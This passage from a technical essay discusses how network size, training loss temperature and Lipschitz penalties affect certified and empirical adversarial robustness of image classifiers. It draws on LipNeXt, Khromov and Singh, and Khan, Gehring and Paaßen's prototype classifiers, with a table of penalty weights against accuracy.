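According to Hu and colleagues, most earlier Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million parameters. These networks often underfitted even CIFAR-100, a dataset of 50,000 training images, and making them larger soon stopped helping. The ImageNet versions of LipNeXt have 1 to 2 billion parameters. LipNeXt raised certified accuracy by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks at a Euclidean radius of 1, and its accuracy kept improving with size.

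The comparison with earlier networks doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the architecture and the optimiser changed too. The steady improvement within the LipNeXt family is better evidence that more parameters help. But the gains from size levelled off in earlier designs, so a larger network helps only if its design lets it use the extra parameters. Prach and Lampert's data-doubling experiment showed that the amount of data matters too.

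The law probably doesn't explain why smaller Lipschitz networks underfit. It limits how much label noise a network of a given size can memorise at a fixed L, but L = 1 in pixel units is a much weaker requirement than L = 1 on the law's scale. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so a typical image is about 14 (0.25 · √3072) away from the average image. A network with L = 1 needs a score of only 0.14 to certify a radius of 0.14 (36/255). Rescaling the images to length 1 and the scores to ±1 changes L from 1 to about 100 (14/0.14).

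The law requires more than about n parameters only when L is below √d. √d is about 5 if d is the effective dimension of 28, and about 55 even if d counts all 3,072 pixel values. At the usual radius, the law therefore requires no more parameters for a robust fit than for an ordinary one. This agrees with Prach and Lampert's finding that Lipschitz networks can fit the CIFAR-10 training set robustly.

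The training loss is a more likely cause of some of the underfitting. Suppose a network with ten classes scores the correct class 0.5 higher than all the others. This gap gives a useful certificate, but cross-entropy converts it into a probability of only about 15%. The loss is 1.87, not much better than the 2.30 for guessing. Training then widens the gaps on easy images when it could be correcting hard ones. Multiplying the scores by a constant, called a temperature, before computing the loss removes this pressure. With a temperature of 40, the gap becomes 20 and the loss is almost zero.

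Khromov and Singh used temperatures of this kind when they limited the product of layer norms to 10 or to 1 in networks of different widths on MNIST1D. The limits made L rise and fall less as width increased, and the test loss followed the same trend.

### Lowering the target

A third approach sets a target for L and penalises the network for exceeding it. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) tested targets from 1 down to 0 in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*. Their network converts each image into a short list of numbers, called an embedding. During training, they added random noise to each image and penalised the network if the embedding moved by more than the target times the size of the noise. One version of their classifier chooses the class whose prototype, a learned example image, has the embedding nearest to that of the input image.

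Targets above about 0.7 had almost no effect, because ordinary training already kept the stretching below that level for random noise. Lowering the target below 0.032 made no further difference. A target of 0 would require every image to have the same embedding, but the classification loss prevents this, so training reaches a balance between the two losses.

The weight of the penalty and the target therefore both affect how far the stretching falls. The table shows the average stretching for random noise and the accuracy on unaltered images, with the target fixed at 0.032. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

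| Penalty weight | CIFAR-10 stretching | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Imagenette stretching | Imagenette accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 78.1% | 0.103 | 76.4% |
| 10 | 0.081 | 75.5% | 0.041 | 66.5% |
| 100 | 0.034 | 67.0% | 0.023 | 30.7% |

On MNIST, the same increase in the penalty reduced accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. Khan and colleagues chose a penalty weight of 10 for their main experiments. With this weight, the prototype classifier kept 53% accuracy on MNIST under a multi-step ℓ∞ attack of size 0.2, while every network trained without the penalty fell to almost zero. On CIFAR-10, the benefit depended on the attack. Under multi-step ℓ∞ attacks, the prototype classifier with the penalty was the most robust of the six models. But an attack that searches for the smallest successful Euclidean change needed an average change of 0.194 with or without the penalty.

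The results are mixed partly because a network can reduce the penalty by shrinking all its embeddings. Halving every embedding halves the Lipschitz constant, but it also halves the distances between the prototypes, so an attacker has to change the image just as much as before.

Random noise is also a poor test of how much the network stretches changes in the worst direction. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so a random change is almost perpendicular to any particular direction. If the network is roughly linear over such a change, an average stretching of 0.081 is compatible with a stretching of 0.081 · √3072, or about 4.5, in the worst direction. Because the embedding has only 64 dimensions, the stretching in that direction must then be at least an eighth of 4.5, or about 0.56, which is 17 times the target.
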